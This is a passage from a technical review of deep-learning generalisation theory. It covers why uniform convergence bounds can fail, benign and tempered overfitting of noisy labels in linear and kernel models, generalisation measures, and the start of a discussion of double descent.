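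The bounds still grew as n^0.48 when γ was set to the median margin, which counts half the training examples as errors, so the choice of γ does not explain the growth. Batch size matters much more. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as n grew, though only about half as fast (in the exponent) as test error. The often-repeated claim that these bounds grow with more data therefore holds only for some training settings. However, at a fixed 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

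Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports no strong evidence that the scores spike around the training points while the boundary between classes stays simple. Such spikes would have been a less troubling explanation, because they would inflate margins on the training data and undermine margin bounds in particular. The thesis instead examines a weakness in uniform convergence itself.

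### The flipped-noise data set

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that such a weakness exists with an example simple enough to work through by hand. Every input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D coordinates, with D much larger than n. Each coordinate is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is close to 32. The labels contain no errors.

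The method trains a linear classifier by taking one gradient step from zero weights. The signal weights become 2nu, which points in exactly the right direction. The noise weights become the sum of each training example's noise multiplied by its label. These noise weights are useless for prediction, but they depend on the noise in every training example.

The classifier is correct when its score times the true label is positive. The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n|u|² = 4 to this product, while the noise's contribution depends on where the example came from.

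| Example | From signal | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| In the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

For a new example, the noise contribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on roughly 4 new examples in 100,000. The classifier does even better on a training example, because that example's noise is part of the weights and adds its squared length to the score. Reversing the noise subtracts that amount instead, which makes the classifier get the example wrong.

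Reversing the noise of every example in the training set S, while leaving the signals and labels alone, gives a new set S′. The classifier trained on S misclassifies every example in S′. Yet S′ was just as likely as S to be the training set, because Gaussian noise is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one.

A uniform convergence bound need not hold for a fraction δ of possible training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter exclude these sets and consider only the models that the method returns on the rest. This is the smallest class that could still yield a guarantee for the method, but the bound can be large even when every model in the class has a true error of at most ε. S and S′ each have a chance of at most δ of being excluded, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ neither is. The class then contains the model trained on S, and the bound must cover the gap between that model's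 true error and its error on S′. The true error is at most ε and the error on S′ is 1, so the bound is at least 1 − ε.

The theorem holds for any ε and any δ up to 1/4, provided D is at least of the order of both n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε). The generalisation gap is then at most ε, but even the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε, including when it covers only the models that gradient descent prefers.

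### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute difference between true and empirical risk. In the example, the model that causes the problem has a low true error and a high error on the sample, a combination nobody worries about in practice. A one-sided bound limits only how far the true risk can exceed the empirical risk, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not apply to it. They argue, however, that existing proof techniques all control the two-sided difference. They show that this includes the standard ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into one for a single network, even though such bounds are usually written as one-sided.

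*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows why no argument of this form could rule out one-sided bounds. If a method predicts well on nearly all training sets, let the class consist of the models it returns on those sets. Every member has a low true risk, so no member's true risk can be far above its empirical risk on any sample. This one-sided bound always exists, but it doesn't explain why the method predicts well, because we must already know that it does to define the class.

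The theorem also covers only particular examples. Besides the linear classifier, Nagarajan and Kolter prove a similar result for an infinitely wide network with exponential units and frozen hidden weights. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They also do not contradict the classical equivalence between finite VC dimension and uniform convergence, because that equivalence requires success on every distribution and here the distribution is fixed. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore overstates the theorem when it credits the paper with proving that *any* uniform bound over a fixed set of models "must be vacuous in deep learning".

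For ordinary networks, the evidence is experimental. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes of points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on samples of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, using SGD with batches of 64. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. To build the bad data set, they moved each training point straight to the other sphere and switched its label. The new data set has the same distribution as the original sample, yet the network misclassified every point in it, even at the larger sample sizes.

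Pictures of the boundary show why. Near a training point, the boundary bulges outwards far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere. Near a random new point, it usually runs between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that this is typical of large networks trained with SGD. The learned function would then be simple enough on a large scale to predict well, but tiny irregularities around the training data would prevent uniform convergence.

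It is unclear how typical this result is. When they gave the outer sphere a radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test data and the bad data set perfectly, so the argument no longer applied. They give an informal argument, but no proof, that a bound meant to cover a range of distributions would still fail in that case.

### Wrong labels set a floor under the gap

A much simpler argument limits uniform convergence when the labels are noisy. Suppose there are two classes and each label, in the training set and in new data alike, is wrong with probability q < 1/2, independently of the input. A model that disagrees with the clean labels on a share e of inputs then has a true error of

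q + (1 − 2q)·e

which is at least q. With q = 10% and e = 5%, for instance, it is 14%. A model that interpolates has no training error at all. Its generalisation gap is therefore at least q, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion.

Even without a trick data set, the largest gap in a class cannot shrink to zero if the class keeps containing models that fit noisy labels exactly. A bound could still be informative, since 14% is far from vacuous. But to show that an exact fit predicts about as well as possible, the bound would have to approach q. Learning theorists normally don't mind losing a factor of 2 in a proof, but here it would leave them with a guarantee of 2q, which is no better than the guarantee for a model that makes many avoidable mistakes. Zhou and colleagues report that Mikhail Belkin, a leading researcher on interpolation, said in a 2019 talk that no uniform bounds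 were tight enough for this and that there was "no reason they should exist".

This argument applies wherever label noise is substantial, so it does not explain the MNIST measurements, which involved no added label noise. It was the main obstacle for defenders of uniform convergence.

### A stand-in for the learned model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned model h may lie outside every class with a small uniform bound. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate instead, a theoretical model Q that behaves much like h but fits the sample less closely. On average over samples, the gap of h splits exactly into three parts:

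L(h) − L̂(h) = [L(h) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [L̂(Q) − L̂(h)]

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence. The first example is linear regression with more features than observations, where h is the minimum-norm solution and Q is the minimum-norm fit to the same data with the label noise removed. Nobody could compute Q in practice, but the proof doesn't require computing it. The lowest possible risk in regression is the noise variance σ², and the last bracket is about σ², which is the part of the gap that can never vanish. Under certain conditions on the features, the other two brackets go to zero and the risk of h approaches the optimum.

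Negrea and colleagues take both their conditions and their treatment of the first bracket from a 2020 theorem by Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and others on when exact fitting does no harm. They first claimed slightly weaker conditions, but had to withdraw the claim after Alexander Tsigler found an error. Their proof uses uniform convergence for part of the argument and a direct calculation for the rest.

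Their second example imitates the flipped-noise construction. Inputs are strings of 2d binary digits, and the label records whether at most half of the digits are ones. The learned classifier errs only on its training inputs with every digit flipped. It almost never errs on new data, but it misclassifies the entire flipped training set, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate redraws the first k digits of each training input at random, which erases the locations of most of the errors. With 1,000 examples of 100 digits each, redrawing 20 digits is enough for their formula to bound the expected gap by about 1.4%.

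Negrea and colleagues warn that such an argument can be empty. If Q forgets the data completely, its expected gap is trivially zero, and all the difficulty lies in bounding the last bracket. If Q is identical to h, the problem is unchanged. Nagarajan and Kolter had already noticed that setting their linear classifier's noise weights to zero gives an obvious surrogate with good bounds. They thought that a bound on this simpler model would not fully explain why the original predicts well. The question has hardly arisen for deep networks, because Negrea and colleagues give a general recipe for surrogates but no worked example with a trained network.

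### Counting only the models that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues keep the original model and change the class. They study linear regression with a few real features and a huge number of "junk" features, each with a tiny variance and no relation to the labels. The minimum-norm solution fits the label noise using the junk features. On new data, the junk contributions cancel out, and the predictions match those of a standard regularised regression on the real features. As n grows, the risk of the minimum-norm solution tends to σ², provided the total variance of the junk features grows more slowly than n.

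Ordinary uniform convergence does badly in this setting. Among all models whose norm is no larger than that of the minimum-norm solution, the largest gap between training error and true risk grows without limit. Restricting the class to the method's typical outputs still leaves the bound too loose. This happens even in the simplest case, where there are no real features. If we reverse the sign of every junk feature and train on the reversed data, the resulting model predicts −y for each original example with label y. Its squared error on the original sample is then (2y)², or 4σ² on average, while its true risk is σ². The difference of 3σ² is three times the gap the bound can allow.

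Their remedy is to consider only models with a small norm *and* zero error on the sample at hand. The troublesome model drops out at once, because it does not fit the original sample. Among the models that remain, they showed that if the norm is at most α times the smallest possible, the worst true risk tends to

α²·σ²

This is the optimum when α = 1. An exact fit whose norm is 10% above the minimum has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. This matters in practice because algorithms outside simple linear regression rarely find the exact minimum. A small norm and an exact fit are enough together here, but neither is enough alone.

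Some would object that this is no longer uniform convergence, since the class now depends on the sample. Zhou and colleagues reply that textbooks have used the same restriction since the 1980s for problems where some model fits the data perfectly. Applying it to noisy data is new, and so is getting the constants right. An existing bound by Srebro and others had the correct general form, but its leading factor was 200,000·ln³(n), and the argument works only if that factor is exactly 1.

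Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result from this one setting to linear regression with Gaussian features in general. If T is the expected squared length of an input and w* is the true coefficient vector, then for any B no smaller than the norm of w*, with high probability every exact fit with norm at most B has a true risk of at most about

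B²·T / n

When enough of the features have small, similar variances, which the theorem expresses as conditions on an effective rank, the smallest norm that allows an exact fit is at most about |w*| + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives

(σ + |w*|·√(T/n))²

which approaches σ² if |w*|²·T is small compared with n. The norm grows with the amount of data in this case too, because each extra noisy label takes some additional weight to fit. The bound has n in the denominator and stays level. So uniform convergence over interpolating models does explain benign overfitting here, contrary to what Belkin expected, and Koehler and colleagues recover essentially the conditions of the 2020 theorem. They also obtain the first such result for the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, although that requires the number of features to grow faster than exponentially with n.

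Little of this has carried over to networks. The proof depends on Gaussian features, and Koehler and colleagues say that applying the method to deep networks remains a challenge. The closest result they discuss concerns random-feature models, which are networks with a fixed random hidden layer. Yang and others found that restricting the bound to interpolating models makes it non-vacuous there, but they did not show that it reaches the optimum. The defenders have therefore shown that a version of uniform convergence can account for exact fitting of noise, which many people had doubted, but not that it accounts for the success of deep networks.

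### Do any of these measures track test error?

A vacuous bound could still be informative if networks with lower values generalised better. Jiang and colleagues tested this in their large comparison, to try to separate measures that are causally connected to generalisation from those that are only correlated with it. Many norm-based measures did poorly. The most promising were measures of sharpness, which describe how much small random changes to the weights raise the training error.

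*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) uses a stricter standard of success. Dziugaite and colleagues test whether a measure correctly predicts which of two trained networks has the smaller generalisation error. Only the order matters, so a bound is not penalised for being a thousand times too large. They argue that a measure should work across all the different training conditions, because one that does well on average can still be consistently wrong under some of them.

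More recent assessments of norm-based bounds are also unfavourable. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes them as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, and adds that many cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants. The position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) is also critical. Theorists continue to work on this approach, however. *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) adjusts Rademacher complexity to account for the training algorithm, and new norm-based bounds for sparsely connected networks appeared in November 2026.

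There is also a mathematical limit on any such measure, which Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023). They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning method and every data distribution. When a class is rich enough to fit the sample in many conflicting ways, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned model can be uniformly tight. This is because the same sample and model can arise under one distribution where the model predicts well and another where it predicts badly, but the bound has the same value in both cases. Spectral complexity and margins depend only on the training set and the learned model, so bounds based on them are subject to this limit.

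Letting the bound also depend on the learning method helps only partly, because the better the method learns across many distributions, the less tight the bound can be. The theorem does not rule out a bound that is tight for the networks and data people actually use, but a theorist would have to assume something about the data to prove that a bound is tight there.

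## When does fitting noisy data exactly do no harm?

A theorist who must make assumptions about the data may as well start with a model simple enough to solve completely. This is useful only if the simple model, like a deep network, can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well on new data. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) showed that kernel machines can do this.

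### Kernel machines on noisy labels

A kernel machine predicts the label of an input x by comparing it with every training input:

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)

The kernel K measures similarity. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − z|²/2s²), falls off smoothly as x moves away from z, while the Laplacian kernel, exp(−|x − z|/s), has a sharp peak at z. Matching all n labels gives n equations for the n coefficients, which have exactly one solution if no two inputs are the same. This is also the minimum-norm solution of a linear model with infinitely many features, the kind of model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to MNIST. It can also be seen as a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed.

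Belkin and colleagues fitted both kernels exactly to six real data sets of images, speech and text. Test error was lowest, or close to it, when the fit was exact. On MNIST the Gaussian machine had an error of 1.24%, and stopping the training early would have reduced this only to 1.21%. Exact fitting did the most harm on a collection of newsgroup posts, where it raised the Gaussian machine's error from 36.15% to 38.75%. But the kernel machines were less accurate than good networks. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images the Laplacian machine got 49% of test images wrong, while the unregularised Inception network, which used the colour versions, got about 14% wrong.

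If those labels were nearly free of noise, fitting them exactly would not conflict with classical theory. Belkin and colleagues therefore also randomised some of the labels. The table shows percentage test errors on MNIST after training on 15,000 images.

| Method | Original labels | 10% of labels randomised | Implied error on original test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, exact fit | 2.39 | 11.41 | 2.7 |
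| Gaussian kernel, exact fit | 2.07 | 12.16 | 3.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60 | 21.21 | 13.6 |
| Vote of five nearest neighbours | 4.32 | 13.06 | 4.5 |

We calculated the last column ourselves. The test labels are noisy too, and one random label in ten is right by chance, so even a perfect rule would have an error of 9%. A rule with error e on the original labels has an error of 9% + 0.9e on the noisy ones, and we solved for e.

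The Laplacian machine reproduced about 1,350 wrong training labels, which lowered its accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image, lost 9 points, about the same as the share of wrong labels. Both methods interpolate, so the harm from fitting noise exactly depends on what the method does between the training points.

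Belkin and colleagues also proved that the usual norm-based bounds can't explain this. Suppose that the labels are noisy and that a function built from the Gaussian kernel classifies every training example correctly, a fixed share of them by a clear margin. With high probability its norm is then at least

A · exp(B · n^(1/d))

where d is the number of input coordinates and A and B are constants. The capacity of the functions with norm at most R grows only like (log R)^d, but fitting n noisy labels takes a capacity of order n, so log R must be at least of order n^(1/d). Most bounds for kernel machines divide a power of the norm by a power of n, and they go to infinity if the norm grows this fast.

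The theorem matters less than it seems to for high-dimensional inputs because n^(1/d) grows so slowly. With MNIST's 784 pixels, it rises only from 1 to 1.014 as n goes from 1 to 60,000. The measured norms are better evidence. On artificial data with two well-separated classes, 1% label noise increased the norm more than tenfold, but the error stayed at the best achievable level.

How quickly a method could memorise noise was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The Laplacian machine needed 7 passes through MNIST to fit random labels and 4 to fit the true ones. The Gaussian machine needed 873 passes for random labels and 20 for the true ones, yet the two machines had similar test errors.

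Belkin and colleagues concluded that theorists were unlikely to understand deep networks before they understood kernel machines. Belkin was more cautious in a later survey, *Fit without fear* (2021), where he wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether kernels can conclusively explain generalisation in networks.

### Two senses of "benign overfitting"

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, defines benign overfitting strictly by three conditions. The trained model fits the training data perfectly, no model in the class predicts new data perfectly, yet the trained model predicts new data almost as well as any model in the class. The first two conditions together guarantee that the model has fitted something it should not have, such as label noise.

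Other authors use "benign overfitting" more loosely, for any model with zero training error and good test performance. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, defines it this way. Under this definition, a network that could have fitted random labels but was trained on clean ones counts as overfitting benignly.

The unregularised Inception network is benign in the loose sense. This does not make it benign in the strict sense, because the CIFAR-10 labels may contain little noise and regularisation improved its accuracy. From here on we use the strict sense, which poses the harder problem for classical theory.

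### Where a linear model can hide noise

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) contains the theorem that gave the phenomenon its name. Koehler and colleagues later recovered the theorem's conditions using uniform convergence.

The setting is linear regression with more input directions than examples. Each label is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ². The inputs have mean zero, and we describe them by their principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which they vary independently. The variances along these axes, in decreasing order, are λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on. Many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the theorem concerns the minimum-norm solution,

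ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y is the list of labels.

Two quantities describe the directions that remain after removing the k with the largest variance:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

Both are effective ranks, which count directions but give less weight to those with little variance. If all the remaining directions have the same variance, r_k and R_k both equal the number of those directions. Otherwise R_k is larger, but never more than r_k squared.

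The threshold k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. It separates a few important directions from a long tail of unimportant ones. The excess risk of the minimum-norm solution then has two parts. One comes from estimating the true coefficients with a finite sample, and it is small if r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, is small compared with n. The other comes from fitting the noise, and up to constant factors it equals

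σ² · ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

Bartlett and colleagues proved both upper and lower bounds on the excess risk, so the condition for harmless noise is necessary as well as sufficient. There must be far fewer important directions (k*) than examples (n), and the effective number of unimportant directions must be far larger than n. If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the excess risk is at least a constant times the noise variance σ².

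### A worked example

Suppose we have 100 examples whose inputs have five directions of variance 1 and a tail with a total variance of 10. We set b to 1 and ignore the other constants. Then r₀, which includes all five large directions, is 15, and r₄, which includes only one of them, is 11. Both are below 100. Removing the fifth large direction leaves only the tail, so k* is 5 in both versions below.

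| | Tail of 10,000 directions | Tail of 200 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each tail direction | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| r₅ and R₅ | 10,000 | 200 |
| k*/n | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| n/R₅ | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Noise term, in units of σ² | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Both columns have the same total tail variance, but spreading it over fifty times as many directions reduces the damage from the noise to about a ninth.

A rough calculation shows why. The tail part of each training input has a squared length of about 10. With 10,000 directions, the tail parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, and their inner product is typically about 0.1. Suppose the five main directions leave an error of e on one training example. The model can remove it by adding e/10 times that example's tail part to its weights, which changes the prediction there by e/10 × 10 = e. The same addition changes the prediction on a new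 input by only about e/10 × 0.1 = e/100. A hundred such changes with random signs add up to about σ/10, whose square, 0.01σ², matches the n/R₅ in the table.

With only 200 directions, the typical inner product is about 0.07. The hundred changes add up to about 0.7σ on a new input, or 0.5σ² when squared. Fitting the training labels disturbs predictions elsewhere because the noise is spread over too few directions.

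The remaining 0.05 is the ordinary error from estimating five coefficients from 100 noisy examples. It does not come from interpolation, since a statistician who knew which five directions mattered would incur it too.

The tail also shrinks the five main coefficients. It adds about 10 to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ and little elsewhere, so the main coefficients are roughly those of ridge regression with a penalty of 10 on the squared length of the weights. Here, that penalty shrinks them to about 100/(100 + 10), or 0.91, of their true size. A tail with a total variance of 1,000 would shrink them to about 0.09 of their true size, and the model would miss most of the signal. So the tail must have many directions and a small total variance.

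### A simple part and a spiky part

In their 2021 survey, Bartlett and colleagues describe all the known benign cases they review in the same way. The fitted function is a sum,

f̂ = f̂₀ + Δ

where f̂₀ is simple and does the predicting, and Δ is "spiky" and fits the noise. In the example above, f̂₀ uses the five main directions and Δ uses the tail. At a training input, Δ is as large as the error it has to cancel, but at a new input it is close to zero.

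Nadaraya–Watson smoothing, which predicts by averaging nearby labels, makes the spikes easier to picture. Each training label gets a weight that decreases with its distance from the point being predicted. If the weight goes to infinity as the distance goes to zero, a training point's own label dominates the average at that point, and the curve passes through it. A short distance away, the method behaves like ordinary smoothing. If the averaging range is chosen well, the error falls as fast with more data as any method's can, despite the exact fit.

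A polynomial can also fit noisy data exactly without harm if its high-degree terms need larger coefficients to have the same effect as low-degree ones. Lavie and colleagues fit noisy points with Legendre polynomials, a standard family that meets this condition because its higher-degree members are smaller on average over the data. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits as much as possible with low-degree terms and uses small amounts of high-degree terms to fit the rest.

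Bartlett and colleagues point out that classical theory explains why f̂₀ predicts well, since it comes from a class simple enough for uniform convergence. The proof that Δ does not harm prediction is new. It depends on the distribution of the inputs, whereas the classical theorems are distribution-free by design.

Bartlett and colleagues call the ridge-like effect of the tail *self-induced* regularisation, which comes from the variances of the inputs. They distinguish it from *implicit* regularisation, which is gradient descent's tendency to find the minimum-norm solution. A benign result in linear regression needs both.

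They conjecture that deep networks split in the same way, which resembles the picture that Nagarajan and Kolter drew from their experiment with two spheres. The variances determine the split in a linear model, but the features of a deep network change during training, which makes the split much harder to find.

### How special are the conditions?

The theorem requires the variances to fall slowly enough to leave a long tail, but fast enough to keep the total finite. If the input distribution is fixed and has infinitely many directions, hardly any pattern does both. Suppose the kth variance is 1/k². The variances beyond the kth then add up to about 1/k, and the next one is about 1/k², so r_k is about k. The threshold k* therefore grows in proportion to n, and k*/n never shrinks. If the kth variance is 1/k, the total is infinite. Bartlett, Long and colleagues considered variances of the form

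λ_k = k^(−α) · (ln(k + 1))^(−β)

and proved that overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1.

Overfitting is benign for a much wider range of variance patterns if the number of directions is finite but grows with the sample size n. The large variances can then fall exponentially fast, as long as every direction also has a small amount of extra variance. Overfitting is benign if the number of directions grows faster than n and the total extra variance grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the typical case. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition that also covers inputs with heavier tails than the original theorem allowed.

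With a fixed set of features, the number of directions can't stay above the number of examples as data accumulate. In the worked example with 10,000 tail directions, the noise term for n examples is approximately 5/n + n/10,000, which is lowest at about 220 examples and rises to 0.5 at 5,000. More data eventually make the exact fit worse because fitting each new noisy label uses up more of the tail. The approximation breaks down near 10,000 examples, where the error peaks sharply (see the discussion of double descent).

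Shamir found a different weakness in the theorem, which assumes that the average label is a linear function of the input. He calls this "the exception rather than the rule in practice". Without this assumption, the minimum-norm solution usually converges to the wrong coefficients, even with an ideal tail. It converges to those of a weighted fit in which examples with longer tail parts count for less. This happens because the weights on the tail must cancel whatever error the other weights leave on each example, and canceling an error takes larger weights when the example's tail part is short. The minimum-norm solution therefore leaves smaller errors to cancel on those examples.

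In his example, the only useful feature, x, is spread evenly between −a and a, the label is eˣ, and the squared length of the tail part is close to the label. For a = 1, the best linear rule through the origin has a slope of about 1.1. The minimum-norm solution weights each example by 1/eˣ, which exactly cancels the relationship between x and the label, so its slope converges to 0 even though it fits every training label.

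He also argues that success on one problem can rule out success on another. A model with no training error minimises every reasonable measure of training error, but the best predictions on new data may depend on the measure. For example, predicting the average label minimises expected squared error, while predicting the median minimises expected absolute error, and the two predictions differ when the noise is skewed. The minimum-norm solution is the same for both measures, so in that case it can't be near-optimal for both.

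Overfitting is benign under weaker conditions in classification than in regression, because only the sign of the output matters. Shamir studied the classifier with the largest margin, to which gradient descent converges in direction for linear models. If the true classes are linearly separable and the tail is suitable, overfitting is benign for almost any distribution of the useful features, for at least some positive rate of wrong labels. Under stronger symmetry assumptions, it is benign at any rate below one half.

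### Benign, tempered or catastrophic

Most of these theorems let the dimension grow with the sample size n, but in practice people collect more data for a task of fixed dimension. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies what happens to the true risk when only n grows, and divides methods into three types.

| Type | Limit of the true risk as n grows | Example of an exact fit |
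|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible risk | Nadaraya–Watson smoothing with infinite weight at zero distance |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible risk, but finite and better than guessing | Nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Infinite in regression, no better than guessing in classification | A polynomial with as many coefficients as data points |

For kernel machines, the type depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, which play the same role as the variances λ_k. If the kth eigenvalue is k^(−α) with α > 1, the limiting squared error of an exact fit is

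α · σ²

The lowest possible error is σ², so the overfitting is tempered. Overfitting appears to be catastrophic when the decay is faster than any such power, and benign when it is slower. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes the method benign but stops it from fitting the data exactly. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, although simulations matched it closely.

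For the Laplacian kernel on d-dimensional data, α is 1 + 1/d. In ten dimensions, the excess error is therefore about a tenth of the noise variance, no matter how much data there is. The same holds for kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks. This is consistent with the Laplacian machine's tiny loss of accuracy on MNIST.

In theory, an exact fit with the Gaussian kernel should be catastrophic, yet it also did well on MNIST. The prediction applies in the limit of infinite data, and Mallinar and colleagues found that the error starts to climb at larger sample sizes when the inputs have more dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so 15,000 of them may have been far too few for the error to start climbing.

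Mallinar and colleagues then trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with broad layers, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped various shares of the training labels. When the network fit these labels exactly, the harm from the flipped ones did not disappear as the number of training images grew. They found the same with all ten CIFAR-10 classes and with handwritten digits. A small network could not even learn that the correct answer was always 1 if a few of its training labels were wrong.

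In the two-class experiments, the error on clean test data, plotted against the share of wrong training labels, approached a straight line with a slope of about one. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, roughly 10% of the predictions on new data were wrong too. In this respect the networks behaved like the nearest-neighbour rule, and much worse than a benign method would.

Stopping early changed the result. On images of the house numbers 0 and 1, the test error of early-stopped networks approached zero as n grew, even with many wrong labels. In a regression experiment, test error fell almost to the optimum early in training. It began to rise once the training error dropped below the noise level, which is when the network must have started to fit noise. So the classical advice to stop short of a perfect fit was good for networks trained on noisy labels. Early stopping hardly helped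 in the kernel experiments, but those used data sets with their original labels.

Mallinar and colleagues note that their data sets were of moderate size at most, and that networks trained on other tasks might still be benign or catastrophic. In *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, notes on lectures by Nathan Srebro, Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) also place practice between benign and harmful, but "much closer to benign". The two judgements are compatible if most real labels are right. With a slope of one, 1% of wrong labels lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, which is easy to overlook.

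Gerbelot and colleagues nevertheless single out benign overfitting as the one case that does not fit the classical understanding of learning. In their account, classical ideas about capacity can accommodate a huge network whose training is biased toward simple functions, but they less easily explain why a method should do well when it drives training error to zero on noisy labels instead of giving up some fit for a simpler function.

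### Trained non-linear networks

The linear theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. A very wide network, started from suitable random weights, behaves during training almost like a linear model with fixed features. But these features do not vary independently in the way the theorem requires, and Bartlett and colleagues describe the setting as somewhat unrealistic. In practice, networks usually change their features as they learn.

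Spencer Frei and others proved in 2022 that two-layer networks that learn features can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error. As Shamir summarises it, the data come from two well-separated clusters, and the units are smoothed versions of the leaky ReLU, which passes on a fraction of negative inputs. Mallinar and colleagues point out that the proof limits the number of examples based on the input dimension, so it does not cover a fixed task with a growing sample.

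In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (May 2026), Litman and Guo aim for a theory that applies to networks of any architecture. Gradient descent uses a network's errors on its training examples to change the weights, but for some patterns of error, the effects on the weights cancel out. Litman and Guo call the patterns that training never reduces the *reservoir*, and the rest the *signal channel*. A pattern that moves no weights can't change any prediction, so noise in the reservoir has no effect on test predictions. The proof holds even if the network's features change a great deal. In one of their experiments, the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to training changed by up to 4.8 times its original size.

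This part of the theory does not by itself explain benign overfitting in the strict sense, where a network fits every noisy label exactly. The reservoir contains only errors that training has left in place, and that network has none. The important question for such a network is what happens to noise in the signal channel.

Litman and Guo argue that SGD limits the damage there. A real pattern pushes the weights in a consistent direction, so its effect on predictions can grow in proportion to the training time T. The random choice of examples for each batch pushes the weights in varying directions, so its effect grows only like √T. Noisy labels also produce a small consistent push, with an effect of order T/√n. This last estimate relies on the assumption that replacing a couple of training examples hardly changes the relevant part of the gradient. The random-label experiments ruled out stability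 in its strongest, worst-case form, so the argument depends heavily on whether this narrower form holds in practice.

The bound on the damage also grows with T, and networks tend to fit wrong labels late in training, so the bound is most informative about networks whose training stops early. It is consistent with the measurements of Mallinar and colleagues, who found that noise did lasting harm to networks trained to an exact fit.

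## Does double descent refute the bias–variance trade-off?

In the worked example with 10,000 unimportant features, the error of the exact fit peaked when there were about as many examples as features. The same peak can appear when the data stay fixed and the model grows. Test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

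The textbook U-shaped curve has no second fall. It is based on the bias–variance trade-off, the claim that a more flexible model has less bias but more variance. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that people often count the second fall among the great mysteries of deep learning and see it as a challenge to conventional wisdom. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, who named the pattern, made a weaker claim in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019), presenting the new curve as an extension of the old U, which forms its left half.

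### Random features, a small network and forests

Belkin and colleagues' clearest experiment used random features on MNIST. Each feature is a wave with a random direction and frequency in the space of images. The waves are fixed, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes, so the model is linear in its N coefficients. When N exceeded the number of examples, they chose the minimum-norm solution.

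With 10,000 training images, test error followed the usual U-shaped curve as the number of features, N, grew, rising to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the model was useless as a classifier. Adding more features quickly reduced the error, eventually to below the lowest point of the U. The Gaussian kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many features, had an even lower error.

The norm (length) of the coefficient vector peaked at the same place as the error, which suggested that large coefficients may help explain the peak in error. At the threshold, the model has only just enough features to fit every label, so it has to use all of them, often with large coefficients, even if they have little to do with the digits. Beyond the threshold, many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly, and the smallest norm among them falls as the number of features grows. For ten points on a line,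 an exact fit with 40 random ReLU features had a norm of about 695, after scaling for the number of features. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159, and the fitted curve was visibly smoother.

Belkin and colleagues also proved a theorem for labels without noise. It bounds the largest error of an exact fit by a constant times

exp(−B·(n/ln n)^(1/d)) · (norm of the true function + norm of the fit)

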